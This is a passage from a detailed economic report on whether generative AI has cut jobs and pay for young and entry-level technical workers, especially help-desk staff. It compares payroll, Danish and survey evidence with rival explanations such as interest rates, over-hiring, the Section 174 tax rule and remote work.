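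For less-specialised technical workers, the cause of the gap matters as well as its size. If the decline mainly affects young graduates, it is less relevant to an occupation that people can enter with a high school diploma and a certificate. Employment has also declined in AI-exposed jobs where few workers have degrees, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to graduates.

Earlier versions of the study put more weight on estimates that compare workers within the same firm. Those estimates still suggest fewer young workers in exposed jobs, but their precision varies between samples, and they changed more than the simple comparison did when the researchers improved their data. The researchers now lead with the simple comparison, which is easier to understand but does less to rule out the possibility that exposed young people happened to work at struggling firms.

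#### The sample of firms

The ADP sample has a higher share of manufacturers and large firms than the American economy as a whole, and very few firms with fewer than ten employees. It also leaves out new businesses, because it includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. If young technicians who could not get jobs at large companies found them at small ones, the study would miss those jobs and overstate the decline in employment.

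A comparison with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, suggests that this matters. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the household survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

The two sources are much closer in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs fell behind in the ADP data but did much better than others in the household survey. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the 2024 responses, which explains part of the difference. Without the weights, the survey's overall gap is 4.7 points.

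About a fifth of user support specialists work for schools, universities and government bodies, which are in the sectors where the two sources disagree. The payroll results may therefore describe support technicians at banks and software companies fairly well but those at school districts badly.

### Less-specialised technical workers of any age

Neither the official counts nor the payroll study shows that less-specialised technical workers as a whole are losing their jobs. Employment grew in user support between 2023 and 2025, and among older workers in exposed occupations through June 2026.

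Total employment can still grow while openings for beginners shrink. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford lab's sample in November 2022. If they also made up 7.4% of the 729,000 user support specialists, an 11% fall in their number would remove about 6,000 jobs. The occupation gained more than three times as many between 2023 and 2025, so the official count could rise despite a loss of that size.

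It isn't known whether that has happened on help desks. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations from the sample, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell only from 19.3 to 19.0 points among firms with records since 2021. This is good evidence that a slump in technology hiring did not cause the overall result, but it also means the result would look much the same whether young help-desk technicians had done well or far worse than everyone else.

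Age is also an imperfect measure of experience on a help desk. Someone who retrains as a technician at 40 is a beginner in the occupation, but the payroll study includes her among the older workers. If employers are mainly avoiding people without experience, she may have as much trouble getting hired as a 23-year-old, but a comparison by age would not show it. A technician who started at 19 could have six years' experience and still be in the youngest group.

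Employment records probably understate generative AI's effect on routine technical work because they leave out some of the most exposed workers. The payroll study's main sample excludes part-time staff, and freelancers who sell scripts aren't on any payroll. US job counts don't include support agents in Manila who answer American customers. Companies can drop these workers more easily than a full-time technician at a large firm.

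The researchers could answer part of the question with the ADP data, which cover more than 730 occupations, including user support. They could follow help-desk technicians by age, as they already follow developers. Grouping technicians by years in the occupation instead would be more informative, because it would separate a 40-year-old beginner from a colleague of the same age who has done the job since leaving school.

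## Pay and the route into technical careers

Demand for technicians can fall without lowering their pay, at least for a while. Managers usually review salaries once a year and rarely cut them, because a cut upsets the people they want to keep. Inflation can still lower pay in real terms. If prices rise by 3% in a year, a technician whose salary stays at $60,000 can buy about 3% less. Leaving a post empty saves more money sooner than holding a salary flat. In US payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI had changed much more than their base pay.

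### Why average pay can rise as jobs disappear

Suppose a help desk has ten technicians. Three beginners earn $42,000, $44,000 and $46,000, and the other seven earn $54,000, $58,000, $62,000, $66,000, $72,000, $78,000 and $84,000. The average is $60,600 and the median is $60,000. When the beginners leave, the manager does not replace them. The average rises to about $67,700 and the median to $66,000, although nobody has had a raise and the company spends 22% less on the team's salaries. If the manager then cut everyone's pay by 5%, the average would still be about $64,300, higher than at the start.

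Pay can also rise because AI has taken over the easier tasks and left workers with the harder ones, as Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise predicts. A salary survey alone cannot distinguish this from the rise in average pay that occurs when there are fewer beginners.

### Median pay since 2022

US consumer prices rose by about 10% between May 2022 and May 2025, and by about 2.4% in the last of those three years. The table uses these rates to adjust median pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

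| Occupation | Starting point | Median then | Median in May 2025 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer user support specialists | May 2022 | $57,890 | $61,860 | +6.9% | −2.8% |
| Software developers | May 2022 | $127,260 | $135,980 | +6.9% | −2.8% |
| Computer user support specialists | May 2024 | $60,340 | $61,860 | +2.5% | +0.2% |
| Computer programmers | May 2024 | $98,670 | $100,390 | +1.7% | −0.6% |
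| All US occupations | May 2024 | $49,500 | $50,980 | +3.0% | +0.6% |

Support specialists and developers lost the same share of their purchasing power over the three years, so specialisation did not protect median pay. For support specialists, the whole loss came before May 2024, while prices were rising faster, so inflation is a simpler explanation than AI.

The figures for mean pay are somewhat different. In May 2022 support specialists earned a mean of $61,580, almost the same as the $61,900 mean for all US workers (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022*, 2023). Three years later the means were $67,330 for support specialists and $69,770 for all workers. After inflation, mean pay fell by about 0.6% for support specialists but rose by 1.3% for developers and 2.5% across all occupations.

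Pay rose by the largest percentage among the lowest-paid support specialists. The 10th-percentile salary rose 12%, from $36,580 to the $40,980 that O*NET OnLine gives for 2025, while the 90th-percentile salary rose 6%. Employers may have paid beginners more or hired fewer of them, as in the ten-person team.

The official survey cannot distinguish between these because it does not follow individuals from year to year. It also calculates most annual pay by multiplying an hourly wage by 2,080 hours, so a technician whose week shrinks from 40 hours to 30 appears to earn as much as before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts wages from older responses to the latest date, which can blur a recent change, and excludes overtime pay and freelancers' earnings.

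### Pay and experience

Comparisons between occupations give little sign that exposure to AI has lowered pay overall. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in more exposed occupations, and it found little or no effect on unemployment. It also cites a study by Dominski and Lee in which rising exposure was associated with lower employment and shorter hours, so workers' income could fall even if their hourly pay did not.

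AI's effect on pay appears to depend on how much an occupation rewards experience, according to *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a 2026 analysis by Davis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. In computer systems design, which employs about a fifth of user support specialists, since autumn 2022 employment has fallen by 5% and average weekly wages have risen by 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally.

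The loss of low-paid workers could explain part of that difference, but probably not all of it. If the missing 5% had all earned half the industry's average pay, their departure would have raised the average by only 2.6%. The effect would be larger if companies had also replaced some of their beginners with senior staff.

Davis's explanation is that AI can reproduce knowledge from textbooks but not what people learn through experience. AI can therefore replace new graduates, who have mostly textbook knowledge, but it helps experienced workers, who use that knowledge only for the easier parts of their jobs.

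To test this, Davis calculated the experience premium (the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds that of entry-level workers) in 205 occupations. The median premium is 40%. It is below 10% for ticket agents and fast-food cooks, and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. He then estimated how wage growth differs when exposure to AI is one standard deviation higher.

| Experience premium in the occupation | Difference in wage growth (percentage points) |
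|---|---|
| None | −0.28 |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05, not distinguishable from zero |
| High (90th percentile) | +0.2 |

By these estimates, the effect changes from negative to positive at a premium of about 50%. The differences are small. On a salary of $60,000, 0.28 percentage points is $168 a year.

A lack of new beginners could also explain part of the pattern. When an occupation stops hiring beginners, its average pay rises most where the premium is high, because beginners there earn much less than everyone else. Where there is no premium, their absence would not change average pay, so this would explain the gain at high premiums but not the loss where there is none.

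It is unclear which side help-desk technicians fall on. The chat agents became fully productive within months, which suggests that experience adds little after the first year. But the best-paid quarter of user support specialists earn at least $79,040, while the lowest-paid quarter earn $49,000 or less. Some of that gap must come from differences between industries and cities, though experience probably contributes too.

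### Danish records of pay and hours

The studies above infer AI's influence from a person's occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked people whether they used AI and linked their answers to official records of their earnings and hours. The paper updates the widely cited *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

In late 2023 and again in late 2024, the researchers surveyed people in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including IT support, customer support and software development. Each time, they invited 115,000 people through a digital mailbox that Statistics Denmark can use to reach every Dane, and about 25,000 gave complete answers. The second survey covered 7,000 workplaces. The researchers checked that respondents resembled the occupations as a whole, and varied the prizes for taking part to test whether people who were more willing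 to respond used AI differently.

By then, employers encouraged 43% of the workers to use chatbots and banned only 6% from using them. Similar firms often had different policies, which made comparison possible. Among workers whose employers offered no encouragement, training or in-house chatbot, 41% had still used a chatbot at work, compared with 93% of those whose employers provided all three. Of the latter group, 28% used one every day.

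The main analysis is a difference-in-differences comparison around ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged use earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not, but earlier records show that this gap existed before the release. Users' earnings and hours did not rise relative to those of non-users afterwards.

The estimates rule out an average effect on pay larger than 2% in either direction two years after ChatGPT's launch, or $1,200 a year for someone earning $60,000. Pay had risen no more for people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, than for others. Total employment had also not changed, to within 2%, at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

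Rigid pay agreements do not explain the result, because among IT support staff covered by collective agreements, about 70% have their pay set within the firm, and among developers almost all do. The work itself changed, as 85% of chatbot users spent some of the time they saved on other tasks. New tasks for IT support staff included connecting AI assistants to support systems so that routine requests no longer needed a person.

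#### Young workers

In Denmark, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in several occupations exposed to generative AI, including IT support and software development, much as it has in the United States. But the fall was no greater at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Young workers' share of employment at those workplaces changed by at most a third of a percentage point relative to other workplaces.

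That limits how much of the decline adoption can explain. Young people made up about 8% of employment in the eleven occupations, and their share fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024. If every encouraging workplace had seen the largest fall that the estimates allow, the total effect would be:

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

This is less than a quarter of the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the wider economy may be responsible, or that firms stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do. The comparison would not show this hiring freeze if it affected firms with and without chatbots to the same extent.

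A Norwegian study had a similar result. Norwegian SciTech News (2026) reports that 35% of workers in Norway used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe. Using three methods, the study found only a slight decline among people starting their careers, too small to be statistically significant.

#### What the design can miss on a help desk

The 2% limit applies to the eleven occupations together. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in IT support or software development separately, but the margins of error were far wider, so they could have missed a moderate change among technicians.

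The study may also miss jobs lost to self-service. If a Danish bank encourages chatbots and its staff stop calling an outsourced help desk, the jobs are lost at the outsourcing firm, which the study may count as a workplace that never encouraged AI. Such market-wide effects are hard to detect by comparing users with non-users. The researchers argue that these effects were small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

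The records also end in December 2024, when the workers were mostly using chatbots rather than agents.

### Moving up from the help desk

A support job can be worth more than its salary if it leads to a better job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, many support specialists become administrators, information security analysts or software developers, and others become support managers or move into sales. In May 2025 the median hourly wage was $29.74 in user support, compared with $47.66 for administrators, $62.11 for security analysts and $65.38 for developers.

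The Bureau does not give a promotion rate, but its projections suggest a rough upper limit. It expected employers to replace 50,500 support specialists a year, just under 6% of the 2024 total. That figure includes people who retire or leave technology altogether, so fewer than 6% a year should be moving up, unless the estimate misses moves between closely related technical jobs.

Such moves are hard to count in Danish records because employers often fail to update an employee's official occupation when her role changes. Of 1,470 survey respondents registered as IT support staff, 13%, or about 190, described themselves as software developers and could have been promoted. But 8% of the 2,799 respondents registered as developers, or about 220, said they worked in IT support, so much of the mismatch may come from vague job titles or from moves in both directions.

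Many people also stay in support or arrive late. In October 2022, only 8% of Danish IT support staff were aged 22 to 25, while 47% were over 40. For them, support may be a career in itself, and a forecast about entry-level jobs is of little use in predicting their prospects.

AI may help some people enter technical careers. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's launch, and the link was strongest for people who had moved into IT support. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that support staff can often choose their own tools and need no formal qualification, so newcomers can use a chatbot to fill gaps in their knowledge. But these workers may instead have started using chatbots because they were new to the job. The survey included only people already working in one of eleven occupations, so it cannot show how many others tried to enter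 and failed.

### Fewer places to start

If employers hire fewer beginners, they will later have fewer experienced people to promote. Suppose a company hires ten help-desk beginners a year and promotes two of them to administrator after three years. If it hires only four and promotes the same share, it gets an average of less than one new administrator a year. The shortage appears three years after the company cuts hiring, when a different manager may be in charge.

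Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument from researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. They draw on the economist Kenneth Arrow's idea that productivity grows through practice, call entry-level tasks "the curriculum" for senior work, and argue that college cannot replace that experience. A company that stops training administrators can hire those its competitors have trained, but this no longer works if the competitors have stopped training them too.

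The argument is weaker for repetitive tasks such as unlocking accounts, which soon teach a technician almost nothing. She learns more from working out why an account keeps locking itself, because that shows her how the company's systems check identity, which an administrator needs to know. If AI took over only the repetition, beginners could learn faster. Some of the software company's chat agents did seem to learn from their AI assistant, but they were able to because the company had hired them.

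Davis expects companies to find traditional training for beginners too expensive in the short run, because AI now does the work that used to pay for it. He adds that they cannot leave newcomers out forever and will have to find other ways to give them experience. Longer apprenticeships or practice on simulated faults are possible, but both would need funding.

### After losing a technical job

Very little evidence shows what technicians earn after AI displaces them, and the closest is again Danish. Humlum and Vestergaard tracked people who, before ChatGPT's release, had worked at workplaces that encouraged AI use, including those who later left. Their hours had not fallen relative to those of similar people who had worked elsewhere. This makes a wave of lasting unemployment by the end of 2024 unlikely, but it does not show how the few who may have lost their jobs fared.

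Pay differences between occupations give an idea of how much displaced workers could lose. At May 2024 median pay, a user support specialist who became a customer service representative would go from $60,340 to $42,830 a year, a fall of 29%. A programmer who moved to user support would lose 39%, while one who became a developer would probably gain. Six months without work would cost the support specialist about another $30,000 before any unemployment benefit.

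Research on mass layoffs in other industries has often found that long-serving employees who lose their jobs earn less for years afterwards. One reason is that their knowledge of their old employer, such as why its warehouse staff share an account, is of no use to the next one.

### Fewer computing students

Students are also turning away from the field. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (October 2026) compares US enrolment with a year earlier.

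| Level of study | Computer and information science | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year undergraduate | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Two-year undergraduate | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Total undergraduate enrolment grew by 0.6%, so a general decline in college attendance cannot explain the fall. The two-year figure is the most relevant to support work, because network support specialists typically need an associate's degree. Because these totals include students in every year of a course, a 12% fall in one year probably means a steeper fall among new students, unless many existing students changed subject.

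The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions uncertainty about AI in technical fields as an influence on enrolment. This is an inference, because the Clearinghouse counts students and gives no cause for the decline. Students may have reacted to AI itself, to news of layoffs at technology companies or to a shortage of junior vacancies that has several causes. At graduate level, new limits on federal loans may also have contributed.

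Smaller classes could eventually make it easier for the remaining students to find work, or push up starting pay. But students who began a two-year course in autumn 2026 will not graduate until 2028, and those who began a four-year course will not graduate until 2030. If employers cut entry-level posts as fast as student numbers fall, each graduate will face as much competition as before.

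## How much of the decline is due to AI

Language models spread through American workplaces during the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades. At the same time, technology companies were ending a hiring boom, and a new tax rule was making software more expensive to develop. Any of these could have reduced hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. The argument that AI caused the decline depends on four premises.

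1. Jobs fell most where people use AI.
2. They fell after AI spread.
3. AI now does the work that the missing workers would have done.
4. No other cause explains the pattern.

AI could also explain only part of the decline. If it explained a third and interest rates another third, the fourth premise would be false, but AI would still have displaced workers.

### Where jobs fell

Two separate sets of records support the first premise. In payroll data, young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses government records that link workers to employers to compare industries within each state. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12.4% in the most exposed fifth of industries and held steady in less exposed ones. Most of the fall was due to fewer hires. Exposure was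 linked to fewer young hires in most sectors, so technology firms alone did not produce the pattern.

The main objection to attributing the decline to AI is that exposed jobs have other things in common, including their sector. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) report that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. A slump in those sectors would look like an effect of AI.

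Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used the same kind of records as Tucker to test how much the choice of industries matters. They shuffled the exposure scores among industries 999 times and each time recalculated how far young workers in "exposed" industries had fallen behind. Shuffling across the whole economy almost never produced a gap as large as the real one, but shuffling only within broad sectors did so about 12% of the time. The evidence that more exposed industries did worse than others in the same sector is therefore fairly weak.

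Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not lose more young workers than other workplaces, which also counts against the first premise.

### When jobs fell

Tucker finds that hiring of young people fell suddenly, relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries, as soon as ChatGPT appeared. This supports the second premise, but the drop may have come too soon for AI to have caused it. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, point out that almost half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies had only been able to build the model behind ChatGPT into their own systems since that March, and OpenAI did not release its business version of ChatGPT until August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. Google sells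 AI and may welcome this conclusion, but the dates are easy to check.

Job advertisements turned down earlier still, with those for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaking in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found a similar pattern in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). They classed an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 20% on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which would include user support specialists as well as programmers. Advertisements for these occupations began to fall behind before 2022, did not fall faster after ChatGPT's release, and stopped falling behind after 2023.

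Unemployment records show much the same pattern. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used monthly benefit claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. Workers in AI-exposed groups normally have a much lower risk than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, and in some quarters from 2023 to 2025 it disappeared. But the risk in exposed groups levelled off after ChatGPT's release, when AI should have been increasing it. These records mostly miss graduates who never found a first job, and they put help-desk technicians in the same group as software developers.

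Employers might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, which could explain a fall in early 2023 but hardly one that began before ChatGPT existed. Frank and colleagues also cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to believe that it could automate more white-collar work, but did not change their hiring plans accordingly.

AI is unlikely to explain most of the decline in 2022 and early 2023, but it is a more plausible explanation for the decline from 2024 onwards. By 2024, more companies were using AI and the models were much better. That is also when the decline in the payroll data becomes noticeable even with the strictest controls. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that it had reached about 16% by October 2025.

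### Who does the work now

Few employment studies can show whether AI does the missing workers' tasks. If a help desk leaves two posts empty, its payroll records look the same whether the remaining technicians use AI, work harder or let requests wait longer.

The best evidence comes from companies whose AI systems answer customers directly, such as Salesforce, and from clients who bought less freelance work while spending more on AI. In both cases, there are specific requests that people used to handle and AI now handles.

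Most employers do not report that AI has changed their headcount. SIEPR cites Census Bureau data in which only 5% of firms say that AI has affected their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said that their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's business surveys show that layoffs due to AI are uncommon and that employers respond to AI mainly by retraining staff.

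These surveys could miss some displacement. A manager who receives fewer support requests because colleagues now ask a chatbot may not know why the number fell. A firm that hires one technician instead of two may not think of this as an effect of AI. Still, the surveys are hard to reconcile with the idea that most employers have already replaced junior staff with AI.

### Rival causes

#### Higher interest rates

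The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Expensive borrowing discourages companies from starting projects that take years to pay off, and they may cancel the hiring for those projects first. If higher rates caused the decline, hiring should have weakened from spring 2022, mostly in industries sensitive to interest rates, and recovered some time after rates came down.

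The start of the decline fits an explanation based on interest rates well. Frank and colleagues also found that the unemployment gap between groups exposed to AI and other groups tracked the interest rate. When they left the interest rate out of their model, exposure to AI seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release. When they included it, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. This result is not decisive, because rates were high in the same years that chatbots spread, so the two influences are difficult to separate.

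Interest rates explain the later evidence less well. They stopped rising and then fell, but young workers in AI-exposed jobs kept losing ground in the payroll data until at least June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. Their measure of sensitivity is crude, though, because it dates from before 2020, mostly captures goods-producing industries, and does not separate young workers from older ones.

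Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment, or about 3 of the 12.4 percentage points. That would leave at least 9 points for all other causes, of which AI is only one. Tucker did not find that interest rates could explain the sudden drop in hires. Frank and colleagues give interest rates a larger role, but they study benefit claims by workers of all ages, so the two results do not directly conflict.

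#### Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and may have had too many people. If overhiring explains the decline, employment should have fallen back to its earlier trend and then stabilised, and the fall should have been limited to technology.

In the payroll data, exposed occupations fell well below their pre-pandemic position. The gap hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms instead.

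Removing software developers from the sample cannot show what caused their own losses. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) come closer to identifying the cause. They find that growth in coding jobs slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release, and that a slowdown in the industries that employ coders does not explain it. Something affected coders in particular, either AI or another cause, such as companies having hired too many of them.

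#### US tax treatment of software costs

Until 2022, American companies could deduct the cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they paid it. Section 174 then made them spread the deduction over five years for work in the United States and fifteen for work abroad, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Suppose a company earns $1 million and spends all of it on the salaries of developers in the United States, so it makes no profit. It can deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year, because the rule allows just half a year's share that year. At a tax rate of 21%, it owes $189,000 on the remaining $900,000.

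*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) found that the limit raised affected firms' cash tax rates by about 10 percentage points and that these firms invested less in research and development. Stanford GSB (2024) reports that many executives had expected Congress to repeal the rule before it hurt them, which could explain why some cuts came later.

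The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, concludes that the tax rule may have reduced hiring of developers but was probably not the main cause of the decline. If it were, the losses should have fallen mostly on people who develop software, whatever their age, and eased after the government suspended the rule in July 2025, which LeadDev's *What the end of Section 174 means for software developer hiring* (2025) describes. But the rule gave companies no reason to hire fewer customer service representatives, and the gap among young workers widened after the suspension. The rule is even less likely to explain the decline in help desk jobs, because help desk staff mostly support existing systems.

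#### Outsourcing

Companies might have moved jobs exposed to AI to cheaper countries, especially after learning to manage remote staff during the pandemic. If they did, American employment should have fallen most in work that people can do remotely, while hiring for the same work grew abroad.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do remotely, and so hard to move abroad, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk. In South Asia, advertisements for call-centre agents fell relative to those for less exposed jobs over the same period, whereas a large transfer of support work to the region would have raised them. Some jobs may have gone to other regions, and an American company that moves its own help desk abroad can still reduce US employment. For software, the tax rule made foreign development less attractive because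 companies had to wait fifteen years for the full deduction.

#### Remote work

New staff learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, which is harder when the team works from home. Employers with remote teams may therefore prefer people who already know the job. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) estimates that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young US graduates.

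One study found that unemployment among young graduates in jobs suited to remote work rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while it fell slightly among older workers in the same jobs. In other jobs, young graduates' relative unemployment rose in 2020 but soon returned to normal. Records from one large company suggest that remote work reduces the hiring of beginners. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed, and went back to hiring them after the offices reopened, except for teams spread over several locations.

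Remote work probably reduced opportunities for beginners, but it explains the recent decline less well. It became common in 2020, whereas young workers in exposed jobs were still falling behind in 2026. Controlling for remote work also removes only a small part of the gap in the payroll data. Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, attribute a much larger role to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found fewer junior hires in exposed jobs. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, and it isn't clear which source is better. Remote work and AI could both be affecting help desks at once, since many of them support users remotely by phone and chat.

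#### A general slowdown in hiring

When employers stop hiring, the youngest group shrinks even if no employer prefers older workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. With 100 at each age, 400 are between 22 and 25. Suppose employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the youngest group falls to 300, a loss of 25%. Every other age group stays the same size because younger colleagues replace those who move up.

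A general slowdown should therefore reduce young people's employment without junior vacancies falling more than senior ones. The New York Fed found this pattern in highly exposed occupations, where advertisements for junior and senior posts moved broadly in parallel after 2022. Westby and colleagues used data from the same company but found that junior vacancies for software developers fell by about 14% relative to senior ones. The New York Fed pooled all highly exposed occupations and used the data company's own seniority labels, whereas Westby and colleagues looked at developers and defined seniority by the years of experience employers required. Developers may be an exception, or the result may depend on how researchers define a junior post.

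Parallel declines in demand for junior and senior staff weaken the claim that employers singled out beginners because AI could do their tasks. AI could still be a cause, since it could reduce demand for both groups.

Earlier recessions provide another test, because language models could not have affected employment then. Meng and Chen measured employment after the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09 in the industries that are most exposed to AI today. The table shows their estimates, converted into percentages.

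| Change in employment | 2001 and aftermath | 2008–09 and aftermath | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Fall for young workers in exposed industries, relative to the other three groups | −15% | −18% | −16% |

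The last row shows how much further exposed industries fell behind others among young workers than among older ones. This gap is about the same size in all three periods, so young workers in these industries can lose this much ground without generative AI. That seriously weakens any argument that treats the age pattern alone as a sign of AI.

In both recessions, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but since 2022 their employment has changed little or risen slightly. The United States has not had a comparable recession since 2022, and the recent fall is outside the range Meng and Chen found in periods without a downturn. An ordinary hiring slowdown would have to be unusually selective by age to have this effect.

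Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether a hiring freeze could explain the decline. A freeze should hurt people in exposed jobs more at 22 than at 18, because those jobs often require a degree and so more people start them at 22 or later. But the researchers found a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree. General weakness in hiring probably explains part of the decline, but it cannot easily explain all of it.

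### What a finding of no effect can exclude

Many studies have looked for an effect of AI on total employment or unemployment and found none. According to SIEPR, for example, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Such results make mass displacement very unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against a small effect.

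Suppose a region has 1,000 help-desk technicians and AI saves each of them 2% of their working time. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, 20 jobs would disappear. A survey accurate only to within 5%, or 50 jobs, could easily miss this loss. Its finding of "no significant effect" would be correct but would not show that no jobs had been lost.

Meng and Chen apply this reasoning to survey data in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026). American workers report using generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours as a result, so each hour of use saves roughly 0.35 hours. Meng and Chen then ask what would have happened if employers had cut jobs to match every hour saved, assuming that workers in more exposed occupations use AI proportionally more.

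They compare the answer with two analyses of a monthly US household survey, both of which they recalculated. One follows the method of the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, and the other follows that of Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study.

| | Budget Lab method | Chandar's method |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Early 2022 to early 2026 | Late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Best estimate of the change in exposed jobs, relative to others | +1.3% | +0.6% |
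| Range compatible with the survey | −4.9% to +7.9% | −4.8% to +6.5% |
| Largest job loss the survey allows, in hours per hour of AI use | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Loss if all saved time became lost jobs | 0.36 | 0.35 |

In both columns, the loss in the last row is smaller than the largest loss consistent with the survey, so neither analysis rules out that all the time AI saved became lost jobs. With the Budget Lab method, that would have meant a fall of roughly 4.5% in exposed jobs relative to others, which is just inside the compatible range.

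This does not mean that such losses happened, since both best estimates are slightly above zero and the surveys are equally compatible with AI having created jobs. The result also depends on strong assumptions, such as employment responding to AI use in the same way in every occupation. Meng and Chen chose some of their methods after seeing results, and the margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is narrow with the Budget Lab method.

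Employment among young workers could fall sharply without a detectable change in total employment, because they hold a small share of jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the payroll sample when ChatGPT was released. If employers converted a saving of 1.4% of all hours entirely into job cuts for this group, the group would shrink by about 19% (1.4 ÷ 7.4). Employers are unlikely to do anything so extreme.

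Reported time savings also leave out problems resolved through self-service and automated support, because those problems never reach a technician. Total displacement could therefore be larger than estimates based on time savings.

The Danish workplace comparison is more informative about young workers because it covers people known to use AI. Meng and Chen roughly calculate that the largest loss of young people's jobs compatible with the Danish results would equal about a third of the time AI saved. If this is right, the time saved did not all turn into job losses for young people at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots, but they could still have lost jobs at those workplaces' suppliers or after 2024.

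### Freelance jobs, first-line support and junior programming

AI's role is best established for short freelance jobs. Within months of ChatGPT's release, posts for work that AI could do fell relative to posts for more manual work on the same platform, so a general loss of clients cannot explain the difference. An early effect is also easier to believe for freelancers than for employees, because a client can replace a freelancer in an afternoon without reorganising a business. The evidence is strongest for writing. For coding, the end of the technology boom probably explains some of the early fall. Requests for small scripts on Upwork have fallen more recently. This fall has no comparison group, but the main cause is most likely that clients now use AI to write the scripts themselves, since models can write most of them and few of the other possible causes would affect a $60 job.

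In first-line support, AI clearly does work that people used to do. S&P Global (2025) quotes Daniel Zhao, chief economist of the jobs website Glassdoor, as saying that a chatbot "might be close to replacing a first-line customer service agent", though he blames sluggish hiring for most of beginners' difficulties. Some employers have cut posts and can show that AI now handles the requests. But the number of US user support specialists rose slightly between 2023 and 2025. AI has therefore probably displaced support workers at particular companies, while its effect on help-desk employment as a whole remains unproven. Young customer service representatives have lost ground, but a general hiring slowdown could explain part of that.

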